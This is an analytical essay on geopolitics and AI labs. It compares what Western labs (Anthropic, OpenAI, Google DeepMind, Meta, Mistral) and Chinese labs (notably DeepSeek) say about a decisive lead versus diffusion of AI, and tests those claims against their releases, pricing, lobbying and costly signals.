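# Diffusion and catch-up versus a decisive lead: what Chinese and Western AI labs say they are aiming for, and what their conduct shows

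## The two pictures, and how conduct can test them

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable AI systems. Several say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can do, though each company defines it differently. Some expect to go on to build superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

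The labs have said less about what should happen after that. An *end-state vision* is a lab's picture of the world it wants once very capable AI exists, including who has the AI, who controls it and who benefits. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in 2026 that the company had never written its vision down, and that a vision is what a company does rather than what it says. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, published the remark in a leaked transcript that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed. People who expect a certain outcome do act on it years ahead, when they decide whether to publish a model, what to charge and which laws to ask for.

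Observers usually sort the visions by country. Western labs supposedly want a responsible leader, or a lead that democracies hold together. Chinese labs supposedly want AI spread widely and cheaply, and an end to dependence on American technology. That contrast is a hypothesis, and labs in the same country differ a good deal. Nine of them matter most here:

- Anthropic makes the Claude models and argues openly for a democratic lead.
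- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini.
- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and makes the Llama and Muse Spark models.
- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew up on money from Liang's hedge fund.
- Zhipu, in Beijing, also goes by Z.ai and makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes Kimi.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes text, speech and video models.
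- Alibaba's Qwen team works inside the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company.

### The case for a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, makes one of the most forceful cases for a lead. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go, and that capable AI may remove that limit. It also argues that the country that first builds a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) gets first use of it in war and hacking, and a large say in the rules that everyone else lives under.

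The paper also makes a safety argument for a lead. When rivals are a few months apart, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which would give them "breathing room" to set rules. Part of that lead would be a safety margin, which the leader could use to develop AI more slowly and carefully without being overtaken.

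Anthropic argues that the lead would last because of compute, the chips and machine time that labs use to train and run models. Export controls, the US and allied rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, keep Chinese labs short of it. A lab with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next AI, strengthens this effect. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own repositories, according to company figures that Fudan University summarised. Chinese labs have kept the lag short (the time between one lab reaching a level of capability and another reaching it). Anthropic says they did this partly by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs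 of another.

Some writers hope for, or fear, much more than a two-year lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* describes a lead large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder must be able to keep that position indefinitely, and they doubt that this is possible. Anthropic does not claim such an advantage. Its paper describes a contest with no finish line, and a lab can hold this modest version of the lead picture without accepting the stronger one.

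The argument is weakest on how the lead would be used. A lead improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down, and the paper's three requests to policymakers (tighter chip controls, action against distillation, promotion of American AI abroad) do not include a slowdown by the leading labs once they are ahead.

### The case for diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through economies and countries, as opposed to its invention. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing does not assume the dominant AI power will be the one with the best model, and so favours systems that are cheap, easy to export and open-weight. A lab makes a model open-weight by publishing its trained numbers, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Diffusion goes alongside catch-up, the effort to reduce the lag behind the leader, including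 by building one's own chips and software.

The strongest argument for this picture is that nobody could keep the gains from AI to themselves. Liang reportedly told investors that AI might one day account for a tenth of human GDP, that no company can hold something that size alone, and that a firm content with 1% will beat a firm that wants 5%. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes this as a forecast in which AGI is open and China manufactures it cheaply, as it does many other goods.

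Open weights also offer independence, because a firm or country that holds a model's weights on its own machines does not need a foreign supplier's permission to keep using it. This appeals to many people outside China. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued publicly that open weights help customers avoid lock-in.

Danger is the least developed part of the diffusion picture. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, and its maker cannot recall it. ChinaTalk noticed that the risks of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting.

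The two pictures also overlap more than their slogans do. Anthropic lists four fronts of competition, and two of them, adoption at home and distribution abroad, are about diffusion. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an English translation from the same unconfirmed source, has Liang saying that the first job of DeepSeek's next model is to help build the one after it. That is a Chinese lab's stated plan for recursive self-improvement, which is central to the lead picture. The pictures differ mainly over whether it matters who gets there first, and whether it is bad for rivals to follow soon after.

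### Weights are close to a public good, and chips are not

Advocates of open models often call them public goods. Economists use the phrase narrowly, for goods that are both non-rival and non-excludable. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a good as non-rival if "one person's use does not diminish the amount or benefit available to others". A good is non-excludable if it is impractical to keep anyone from using it.

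Published weights nearly fit the definition of a public good. Copying a file takes nothing away from anybody, and once thousands of people have it the lab cannot take it back, though some licences restrict what users may do with it. Compute is not a public good, because a chip answering one person's question cannot answer another's at the same moment, and its owner can turn people away. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes weights without the means to run them as "inert" and calls frontier models impure public goods. It compares these models to a free library so vast that ordinary readers cannot find a book without hiring a guide.

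Access to chips matters to both pictures. After a lab publishes a very large model, a small firm in Nairobi still has to rent machines to run it or pay someone who has them, so the price of hosted use is as good a measure of diffusion as the licence is. In the decisive-lead picture, chips make a lead defensible. No government could enforce export controls on a file that anyone can copy, but *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the argument that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable and excludable, and because a handful of firms control its manufacture.

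### What each picture predicts

If lab leaders mean what they say, their conduct should follow a pattern. The last column is there because a company that only wants money would also do many of these things.

| Conduct | A lab that wants a protected lead | A lab that wants diffusion | A lab that only wants to make money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Keeps weights closed and holds back dangerous models | Publishes its best model, the same one it sells | Opens up when behind, closes when ahead |
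| Prices | High enough to pay for the next model | Near cost, even where customers would pay more | Cheap while winning customers, dearer afterwards |
| Access for rivals | Blocks distillation and refuses some countries | Helps others reproduce its work | Helps only those who pose no threat |
| Lobbying | Asks for export controls, and for binding rules on itself | Asks for freedom to publish and for wider access to chips | Asks for rules that burden competitors |
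| On reaching the front | Slows down and spends its margin | Goes on publishing | Speeds up and stops sharing |

A closed American leader that lobbies against Chinese rivals fits the first and last columns, while a Chinese follower with cheap open models fits the second and last. Most of what the labs do every day fits one of these pairs of columns.

### Belief or constraint

There are two explanations for nearly everything in the record. A lab may publish its weights because its leaders believe AI should belong to everyone, or because few customers would pay for the second-best model if they could not download it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers compete on other axes because of both limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities. Liang reportedly said that another lab's openness felt forced (the transcript blanks out its name), while DeepSeek had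 wanted to be open from the start, but anyone in his position would say so.

The concept of costly signals, from international relations, can help test stated aims against conduct. A 2023 brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it backs down. Public promises can commit the sender to a course of action. Other signals cost money at the start, over time, or only until the sender earns it back. The brief applies the concept to companies as well as states, and classes Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another firm had released something comparable as a signal with continuing costs.

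Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal's credibility depends on how much sending it would hurt a dishonest sender, even though an honest one may find it easy. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from an action that a lab interested only in market share would also have taken.

By that standard, openness from a lab that is behind is weak evidence. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that economists can explain open-sourcing without altruism, as a way to cut costs or win price-sensitive customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model in which openness varies for commercial reasons alone. An established developer sets a fee and a degree of openness, a customer firm builds a product on the developer's model and gets better at using it, and then a competitor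 arrives. If the customer's experience does little to tie it to the developer's model, the developer opens up fully and charges a high fee while it can. If experience ties the customer somewhat, the developer keeps the fee high and shares less, because whatever it publishes also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt. If experience ties the customer tightly, the developer cuts its fee and shares more again.

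None of those three strategies combines full openness with a low fee. DeepSeek says it does both, although as a challenger and not as the established firm. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reproduced remarks in which Liang said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its code and papers. According to the leaked transcript, at a return of about six times cost, nobody else can host the model cheaply enough to undercut DeepSeek, but at a hundred times cost they could.

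Low prices look like the better evidence. Liang reportedly said that doubling DeepSeek's prices would nearly double its revenue, since customers would hardly use it less. He reportedly added that the company had nonetheless cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been, and that the staff cheered. If that is accurate, the cut cost DeepSeek significant revenue. But Liang was talking to investors, described restraint as a strategy that improves the odds of reaching AGI, and still expected to recover the cost of hardware in ten months.

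In the West, the same problem arises with lobbying. Each of Anthropic's three requests would hurt companies that undercut it on price, whether or not its argument about authoritarian power is right. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critic's newsletter essay, accuses the company of not questioning its beliefs, which is a different charge from self-interest. If Anthropic asked for a binding limit on its own training runs, that would be better evidence of its motives than another paper on chips.

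### Two observations that would tell most

One test is whether a Chinese lab stays open once it is ahead. Yoder's warning about rising states applies to labs too, since cooperation from an actor that is still weak is little evidence of what it will do when the constraints lift. A lab that published the full weights of the world's best model, when customers would have paid a leader's price for it, would be giving up the hundredfold return that Liang described. Liang has reportedly said that DeepSeek's strongest models will probably stay open, which The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* also reported. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so by that estimate no Chinese lab had yet had to choose whether to stay open while in the lead.

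The other is a Western leader slowing down to its own disadvantage. Anthropic took a step in this direction in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking abilities, and gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic gave up sales, but this did not obviously slow its research, and a lab can still use a model in-house while withholding it from the public. Anthropic has also moved in the other direction, amending a core safety principle as competition grew. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called this the end of a "veneer of safety".

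A lab may believe in slowing down and still never do it. Yoder points out that even well-meaning states hold back from cooperative gestures because the gestures leave them exposed, and a lab that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. A pause by the leading lab would therefore be strong evidence of its aims, but the absence of a pause is weaker evidence than the lab's critics suppose.

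A costly act also does not bind whoever runs the lab next. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, in which decision-makers and their aims change. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. OpenAI, which keeps its flagship models closed, released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

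## What Western lab leaders say they want

Western lab leaders have written a lot about the world they hope for, and their hopes differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to get ahead and then let other countries join on certain conditions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once promised to help a rival finish first and now offers a personal AGI to everyone on Earth. Mistral, a French company, sometimes describes aims closer to DeepSeek's than to Anthropic's. None of these leaders says they aim to dominate the world, though some of their critics and a few of their admirers read them that way.

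### Anthropic: a coalition with terms of entry

Amodei proposed what he calls the "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and economic growth. He expects "powerful AI", by which he means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He also calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

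In the plan, a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines. This gives the coalition a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage. It uses the advantage both to build military superiority (the stick) and to offer the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries join, the holdouts become isolated, until even the worst of them would do better to stop competing and take the same deal.

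If all of this worked, Amodei thinks it might lead to an "eternal 1991", making permanent the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He also expects AI to weaken autocracies from inside. Democracies could offer information services that autocrats cannot block, and dissidents could carry an AI as skilled at undermining dictators as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

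Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomes Amodei's strategy and imagines Beijing receiving AI's benefits if it ends its aggression toward Taiwan, Japan and India. Corr thinks this would require democracies to have a monopoly on the most powerful AI. Arena Magazine described one possible result as the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. Both go slightly beyond what Amodei wrote. Amodei would answer that anyone can join the coalition, but a Chinese official would struggle to tell a coalition that has military superiority, withholds chips and equips dissidents from one that simply wants to be in charge.

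The carrot is also hard to reconcile with another part of the essay. Amodei writes that if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poor countries, this would be "a terrible moral failure". He hopes that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. In his dream scenario the developing world grows by 20% a year, which would take sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a head to China's present level in five to ten years. (Ten is the closer estimate, since at that rate $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten.) But using these benefits as a bargaining chip requires a willingness to withhold them, even from patients who need a new drug just as much when their government has turned the coalition down.

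By January 2026 Amodei was writing mainly about dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks the actors who might use powerful AI to seize power or to keep it:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, which could turn it on their own citizens.
3. Undemocratic countries that host large datacenters, which their governments could seize.
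4. AI companies, an entry that he admits is awkward for the head of one to write.

Amodei's remedy for the first danger is still a lead. He hopes that the United States and its allies will achieve "predominance" in powerful AI, so that they can defend themselves, contain autocracies and limit what autocracies do with the technology. He finds a balance of power inadequate for two reasons. Recursive self-improvement might let the leader pull away, and even a stable balance could leave the world split into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government safe from the others and free to repress its own people. Deterrence between states would not prevent that domestic repression, which is much of what he fears.

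Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He finds fully autonomous weapons a harder case because they have legitimate uses in defending a democracy, and he asks for extreme caution with them. His main fear is that too few people would have "fingers on the button". A drone army could let a handful of people do what used to take thousands of soldiers, some of whom might have refused.

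Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, finds this view shockingly simplistic. It sees a story of good democracies stopping bad autocracies, told by a man who supplies AI to the world's most lethal military. That criticism is unfair, given the second entry on Amodei's list. But the magazine has found the weak point in his ranking, which depends on democracies' safeguards holding. Amodei himself writes that these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

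Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China also describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, all the leading labs are American, and they have the growing lead that Anthropic asks for. Chinese labs do not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, and they compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. American AI is "the backbone of the global economy", and this attracts allies and talent, which extends the lead. Washington uses its advantage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

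In Anthropic's full bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, roughly where Anthropic put them in May 2026, although its introduction has Chinese firms catching up with and even overtaking the United States. The scenario is bad mostly because of adoption. Beijing puts slightly weaker AI into its economy and armed forces faster than democracies do, and Chinese hackers become more dangerous. Huawei and Alibaba datacenters also serve cheap, good-enough models across the poorer parts of the world, which someone who favoured diffusion could describe as a success.

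In June 2026 Amodei revised the entente in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, agree on safety rules, defend each other and share AI's benefits. Countries no longer have to support a strategy to promote democracy, as they did in the 2024 version, but they must meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. *Policy on the AI Exponential* also does not use the phrase "eternal 1991". Amodei expects that some countries less naturally aligned with democracies would accept the standards. He adds that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs and that ideally the whole world would join.

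He still supports a lead as strongly as before. He objects to treating AI as a trade policy tool for spreading American technology around the world, because he thinks AI will reshape geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did. He writes that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, objects to the strategy for a different reason. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he argues that "scaling quickly" means racing to AGI, that China would then race too, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He expects labs to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and says both countries would then lose, whoever got there first. He wants each government to set safety standards and to allow only "tool AI", AI that people can control and use for specific goals, until a developer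 can show that its AGI is controllable.

Amodei accepts that loss of control is a real danger but says theory alone does not show that it is probable. The dispute is therefore about whether AI that nobody controls is a more likely disaster than AI that a dictator controls. Anyone who thinks uncontrolled AI is much more likely should reject the entente, even if they dislike the Chinese government.

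### OpenAI: from assisting a rival to a personal AGI for everyone

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit laboratory. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity, and promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power". The Charter does not discuss China, the United States or democracy.

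The most unusual promise is OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

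OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. But it also said that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project.

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, by which time the situation the clause covers was no longer remote. Amodei had written in January that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take longer. He uses the term for a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which would probably meet the Charter's definition of AGI too. No critic could identify a day on which OpenAI broke this promise, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, how good the rival's odds are, and what counts as assistance, and because the clause doesn't cover what to do when several labs get close together.

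*Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'* (Ma, 2024) describes an opinion piece that Altman wrote for the *Washington Post* in July 2024. In it, he gave readers a choice of two futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments use AI to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He asked for an American-led coalition with strong security to protect its lead, many more datacenters and power plants, and a clear policy on exports and foreign investment. He also wanted new ways to set global norms, and suggested ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, as a model. In an interview with Axios (2024), he complained that Washington was not showing the seriousness the moment required.

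Altman proposed this about three months before Amodei's entente essay, and the two coalitions look alike. In 2018 OpenAI would have helped any project that was safe and shared its values, but in 2024, for Altman, the winner had to be on the democratic side.

Altman described the choice differently again in *Our principles*, published in April 2026. He writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence, or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants the latter. The danger he describes is now concentration of power in companies like his own, and he does not mention authoritarian governments. His five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under democratization, he says that democratic processes, and not only AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI.

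The stop-and-assist promise is not among the five. The closest statement is under resilience, where Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the 2018 clause, with no trigger and no offer to stop competing. But it suits a world with several leading labs better, because OpenAI would not have to pick one of them to help.

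In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), published in June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the fullest account of the world they want. They compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. They want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", and they think a future with widely spread power is safer because more people can help to build society's defences. They also want an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work falls behind.

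Altman and Pachocki also want to build an automated AI researcher. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and they expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. If they are right, the company that owns the automated researcher will have something far more valuable than the personal AGI it hands out. They list both goals without saying how everyone else would keep up.

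### Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks mostly about international institutions. In interviews in early 2025 he suggested a joint research centre for the last steps to AGI, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva funded by many governments. He also wanted an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. Above both, he wanted a body like the United Nations, through which many countries would help decide how to use the technology. This is further from a national lead than anything Altman or Amodei has proposed. Amodei says he is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, though he sees some chance of global restraint on biological weapons.

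Hassabis has also said that democracies should lead in AI development. He and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote this on the company's blog in February 2025, in a post introducing new AI principles from which Google had dropped its earlier pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. A democratic lead is compatible with a shared laboratory if democracies lead for now and everyone shares the final steps, but that leaves open whether China would be included in the laboratory. Hassabis does not sound alarmed about China. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind the best Western ones, but that Chinese labs had yet to show they could make breakthroughs beyond the frontier.

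Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already taken a position close to OpenAI's 2026 one in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter from July 2025 that proposes nothing like an entente. He says others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole of its output. Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, partly through devices such as smart glasses.

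A year earlier, Zuckerberg had discussed China directly in an open letter defending open-source AI. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, since spies could steal them anyway, and would mainly hurt smaller companies and universities that could not afford to build their own. He said America would keep its advantage by having the best open ecosystem. This was an argument for keeping a lead through diffusion, a position that the usual contrast between the two camps leaves out. By 2025 he was also saying that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

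Mistral barely has a vision for AGI. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the company in Paris in 2023 and runs it, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. It tells European governments and companies that they can run its AI on their own machines, without depending on an American supplier that might change its terms.

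People make much the same case for Chinese open weights. Unlike Chinese labs, though, Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips, and no foreign government is trying to hold it back. Independence is also the one thing a European lab can sell that OpenAI cannot, so Mistral would probably talk this way whatever Mensch believed.

### What each of them would share

Nearly all of these leaders promise to share AI with the world, but they differ on what they would share and who could withdraw it.

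Amodei would have a coalition share the products of powerful AI, such as medicines and economic growth, along with chips and AI for defence among allies. The coalition could withhold any of these. Altman and Zuckerberg would give everyone an AI assistant, but the company would ordinarily run the model, set the price and be able to change or withdraw the service. When Mistral publishes a model's weights, users have the model itself, and Mistral cannot recall it. Hassabis's proposed institutions would give governments some control over the last stage of AI development, which none of the others offers individual users.

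OpenAI's central claim is that wide access spreads power. Altman and Pachocki write that many people, companies and countries should be able to "build, benefit, and hold power". But their own comparison to household electrification in the 1920s shows that people can benefit without holding power. Households got light and refrigerators, while the utilities kept the power stations. Similarly, a farmer with a free chatbot has gained a lot but has no say in what the next model will be like. OpenAI could narrow this gap by publishing weights or by accepting the democratic control over key decisions that Altman says he wants, but not by offering free accounts.

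The leaders also disagree about how much it matters if rivals are close behind. Anthropic wants Chinese labs to be a year or two behind, and in its pessimistic scenario for 2028 they are close enough for Beijing to gain the advantage through faster adoption. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg accepts that China will have access to American models. OpenAI's two vision texts from 2026 do not discuss the gap.

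### What essays and charters can prove

The same company writes differently for different readers. In January 2026 Amodei devoted several pages to how democracies might abuse AI, and complained about American policymakers who deny that AI carries any risk. Four months later Anthropic wrote a paper aimed at those policymakers. It praises the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI and imagines them succeeding, and neither of its two scenarios includes a democracy turning AI on its own citizens. In June Amodei wrote, under his own name, that diffusing a national technology stack was the wrong way to think about AI. These positions can be reconciled, since a country can sell AI to its friends and still think that sales are beside the point. But someone who read only the May paper would find a simpler view there than the one Amodei seems to hold.

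OpenAI similarly included a more demanding idea in an essay for the public but left it out of a policy agenda for the government officials who could act on it. The agenda, published on 3 June (OpenAI, 2026), was built on the same five principles as Altman's April post. Its longer-term ideas included international bodies to coordinate on AI risks, safeguards and security incidents. The essay by Altman and Pachocki appeared five days later, and the international organisation it described would also make it possible to slow development down.

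A company's vision can also justify what it wants to do anyway. The Decoder, a German AI news site, suggested that Altman's principles were partly an indirect answer to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Altman himself writes that OpenAI's purchases of huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue look weird, and that a belief in universal prosperity drives them. The spending cannot confirm that belief, because a company that only wanted to outbuild its competitors would buy the same chips.

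Amodei's inclusion of AI companies among the threats carries more weight because it is embarrassing for him to say. Even so, it is hard to show that his candour has harmed him. Amodei notes that people warned him that disagreeing publicly with the government would bring unfavourable treatment, but that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. Anthropic also sells itself as the careful lab, and warnings about AI are part of that reputation.

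The mission statements in OpenAI's annual filings show how its stated aims have changed. According to Fortune (2026), in 2016 and 2017 the company described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it wanted to help build safe AI, spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and share its work openly. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that by the 2024 filing only one sentence remained, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, told Fortune that with no explicit mention of safety in the mission, it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety.

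Ebrahim's worry applies to the essays as well. Nobody can show that a company has failed to benefit all of humanity, at least not in time to do anything about it. Outsiders can later check a statement that includes a number or a condition, and the 2018 clause had both, despite its loopholes. In April 2026, Altman made one checkable promise, that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. The same post does not mention the stop-and-assist clause, but OpenAI has kept the Charter online, so readers cannot tell whether the company still means it.

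## What Chinese founders and companies say they want

Chinese founders have published less than Amodei or Altman about the world they hope for. Most of their statements come from interviews, conference speeches, a stock-exchange filing and one leaked meeting. They also tend to talk about reaching AGI, spreading it, and ending China's dependence on foreign technology as if they were one aim. A company can have any of these aims without the others. It could want AGI and plan to keep it to itself, give away today's models without expecting AGI, or build on Chinese chips only because it cannot buy American ones.

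### Liang Wenfeng in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, the month his hedge fund, High-Flyer, named DeepSeek, Liang gave his first public interview in more than a decade in business. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), he told Yu Lili of Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, that the company would build AGI out of curiosity. He suspected that human thinking might essentially be a process in language, so that human-like AI might grow out of language models, and he wanted to find out. He doubted that anyone could find a commercial reason for such research. He compared the fund's expensive chips to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people at home eager to play.

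Before DeepSeek had a model, Liang already said he wanted to spread the technology. The company planned to publish most of its results, and he hoped that even a small app could use large models cheaply, so that a few people and companies would not monopolise them. He gave up nothing by saying this so early, but he also can't have been making excuses for a strategy that weak sales had forced on him.

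Liang talked much more about China in his second Waves interview, in July 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated. He argued that China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding". For thirty years, he said, its technology companies had waited for better hardware and software to arrive from abroad, as if Moore's Law (the steady doubling of what a chip can do) fell out of the sky. People often said that Chinese AI was a year or two behind America's, but Liang thought the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower if it only imitated.

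By this standard, a lab that copies each American advance within a month is still dependent, despite its very short lag. Liang credited Western-led communities with creating the progress that everyone else relied on, and he wanted China to contribute to that progress rather than cut itself off from Western research. He applied the same reasoning to chips. He argued that Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, led because a whole technical community worked with it and could see the next generation coming, while Chinese chip projects struggled with second-hand information. He concluded that someone in China had to work at the frontier, and that publishing the results would help such a community form.

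Liang also told Waves that a closed model gives its owner only temporary protection, and that secrecy had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He said DeepSeek's protection was its team, which learned by doing the work. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one, since it earned the company respect. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed, he said DeepSeek would not.

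Liang argued that secrecy protects nobody for long, but in the same interview he said that although Nvidia's chips contain no secrets in theory, building a team and catching up with the next generation takes so long that Nvidia's position is quite safe. This weakens his argument, because temporary protection can be very valuable if the owner keeps renewing it. His argument that openness attracts researchers is stronger, because that benefit does not depend on how quickly rivals can copy.

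### The investor meeting of May 2026

Liang had taken no outside money for years, but by May 2026 he was raising it. On 20 May he reportedly spoke to investors online for about four hours. Two days later, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that he had put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. In July, a PDF of a purported transcript spread on Chinese social media. On 22 July, an outlet called elsewhere gathered 52 remarks from several sources for *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"; elsewhere, 2026). The business site Huxiu posted the full text the next day as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* ("Record of Liang Wenfeng's talk, from a WeChat group"; Huxiu, 2026).

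Huxiu, which had not heard the recording, warned readers that software had transcribed it, that an AI had then tidied the text without separating the speakers, and that names and figures might be wrong. Some of the errors change the meaning. For example, in Huxiu's text Liang seems to describe *not* open-sourcing as a concession to the public, while in elsewhere's version the concession is open-sourcing, which fits the surrounding text.

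Another error affects what Liang said about catching up. An investor asked how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between an unsolved research problem and reaching two levels of performance, which the transcript prints as "Office" and "MIS". The Low Down explained "MIS" as the name of DeepSeek's own training software, but the two words are much more likely to be Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models, garbled by speech recognition. If so, Liang thought DeepSeek was fairly sure to match Opus, while matching Mythos was only a goal.

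The gist of the transcript is probably genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests that the meeting took place. They also reported, separately from the transcript, that he had promised in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models. Individual sentences and figures in the transcript are less reliable, and Liang was trying to raise money from the people he was addressing.

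### Why Liang says the vision requires openness

Liang reportedly told the investors that DeepSeek insists on open source because its vision requires it. He described that vision as goodwill toward the world and a wish to make something useful, and said it organised the company, which had no performance targets and hardly any departments. ChinaTalk adds that researchers spend at least half their time on projects of their own choosing. Publishing makes them proud, which keeps them together, and Liang said a stable team was the one interest he could not compromise on. He said that if nobody left, DeepSeek would certainly reach AGI eventually.

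Openness is therefore partly a way of keeping staff. Liang said that the funding round had largely removed the risk of departures because employees now held valuable share options. If so, DeepSeek has less need of openness to retain them than it used to.

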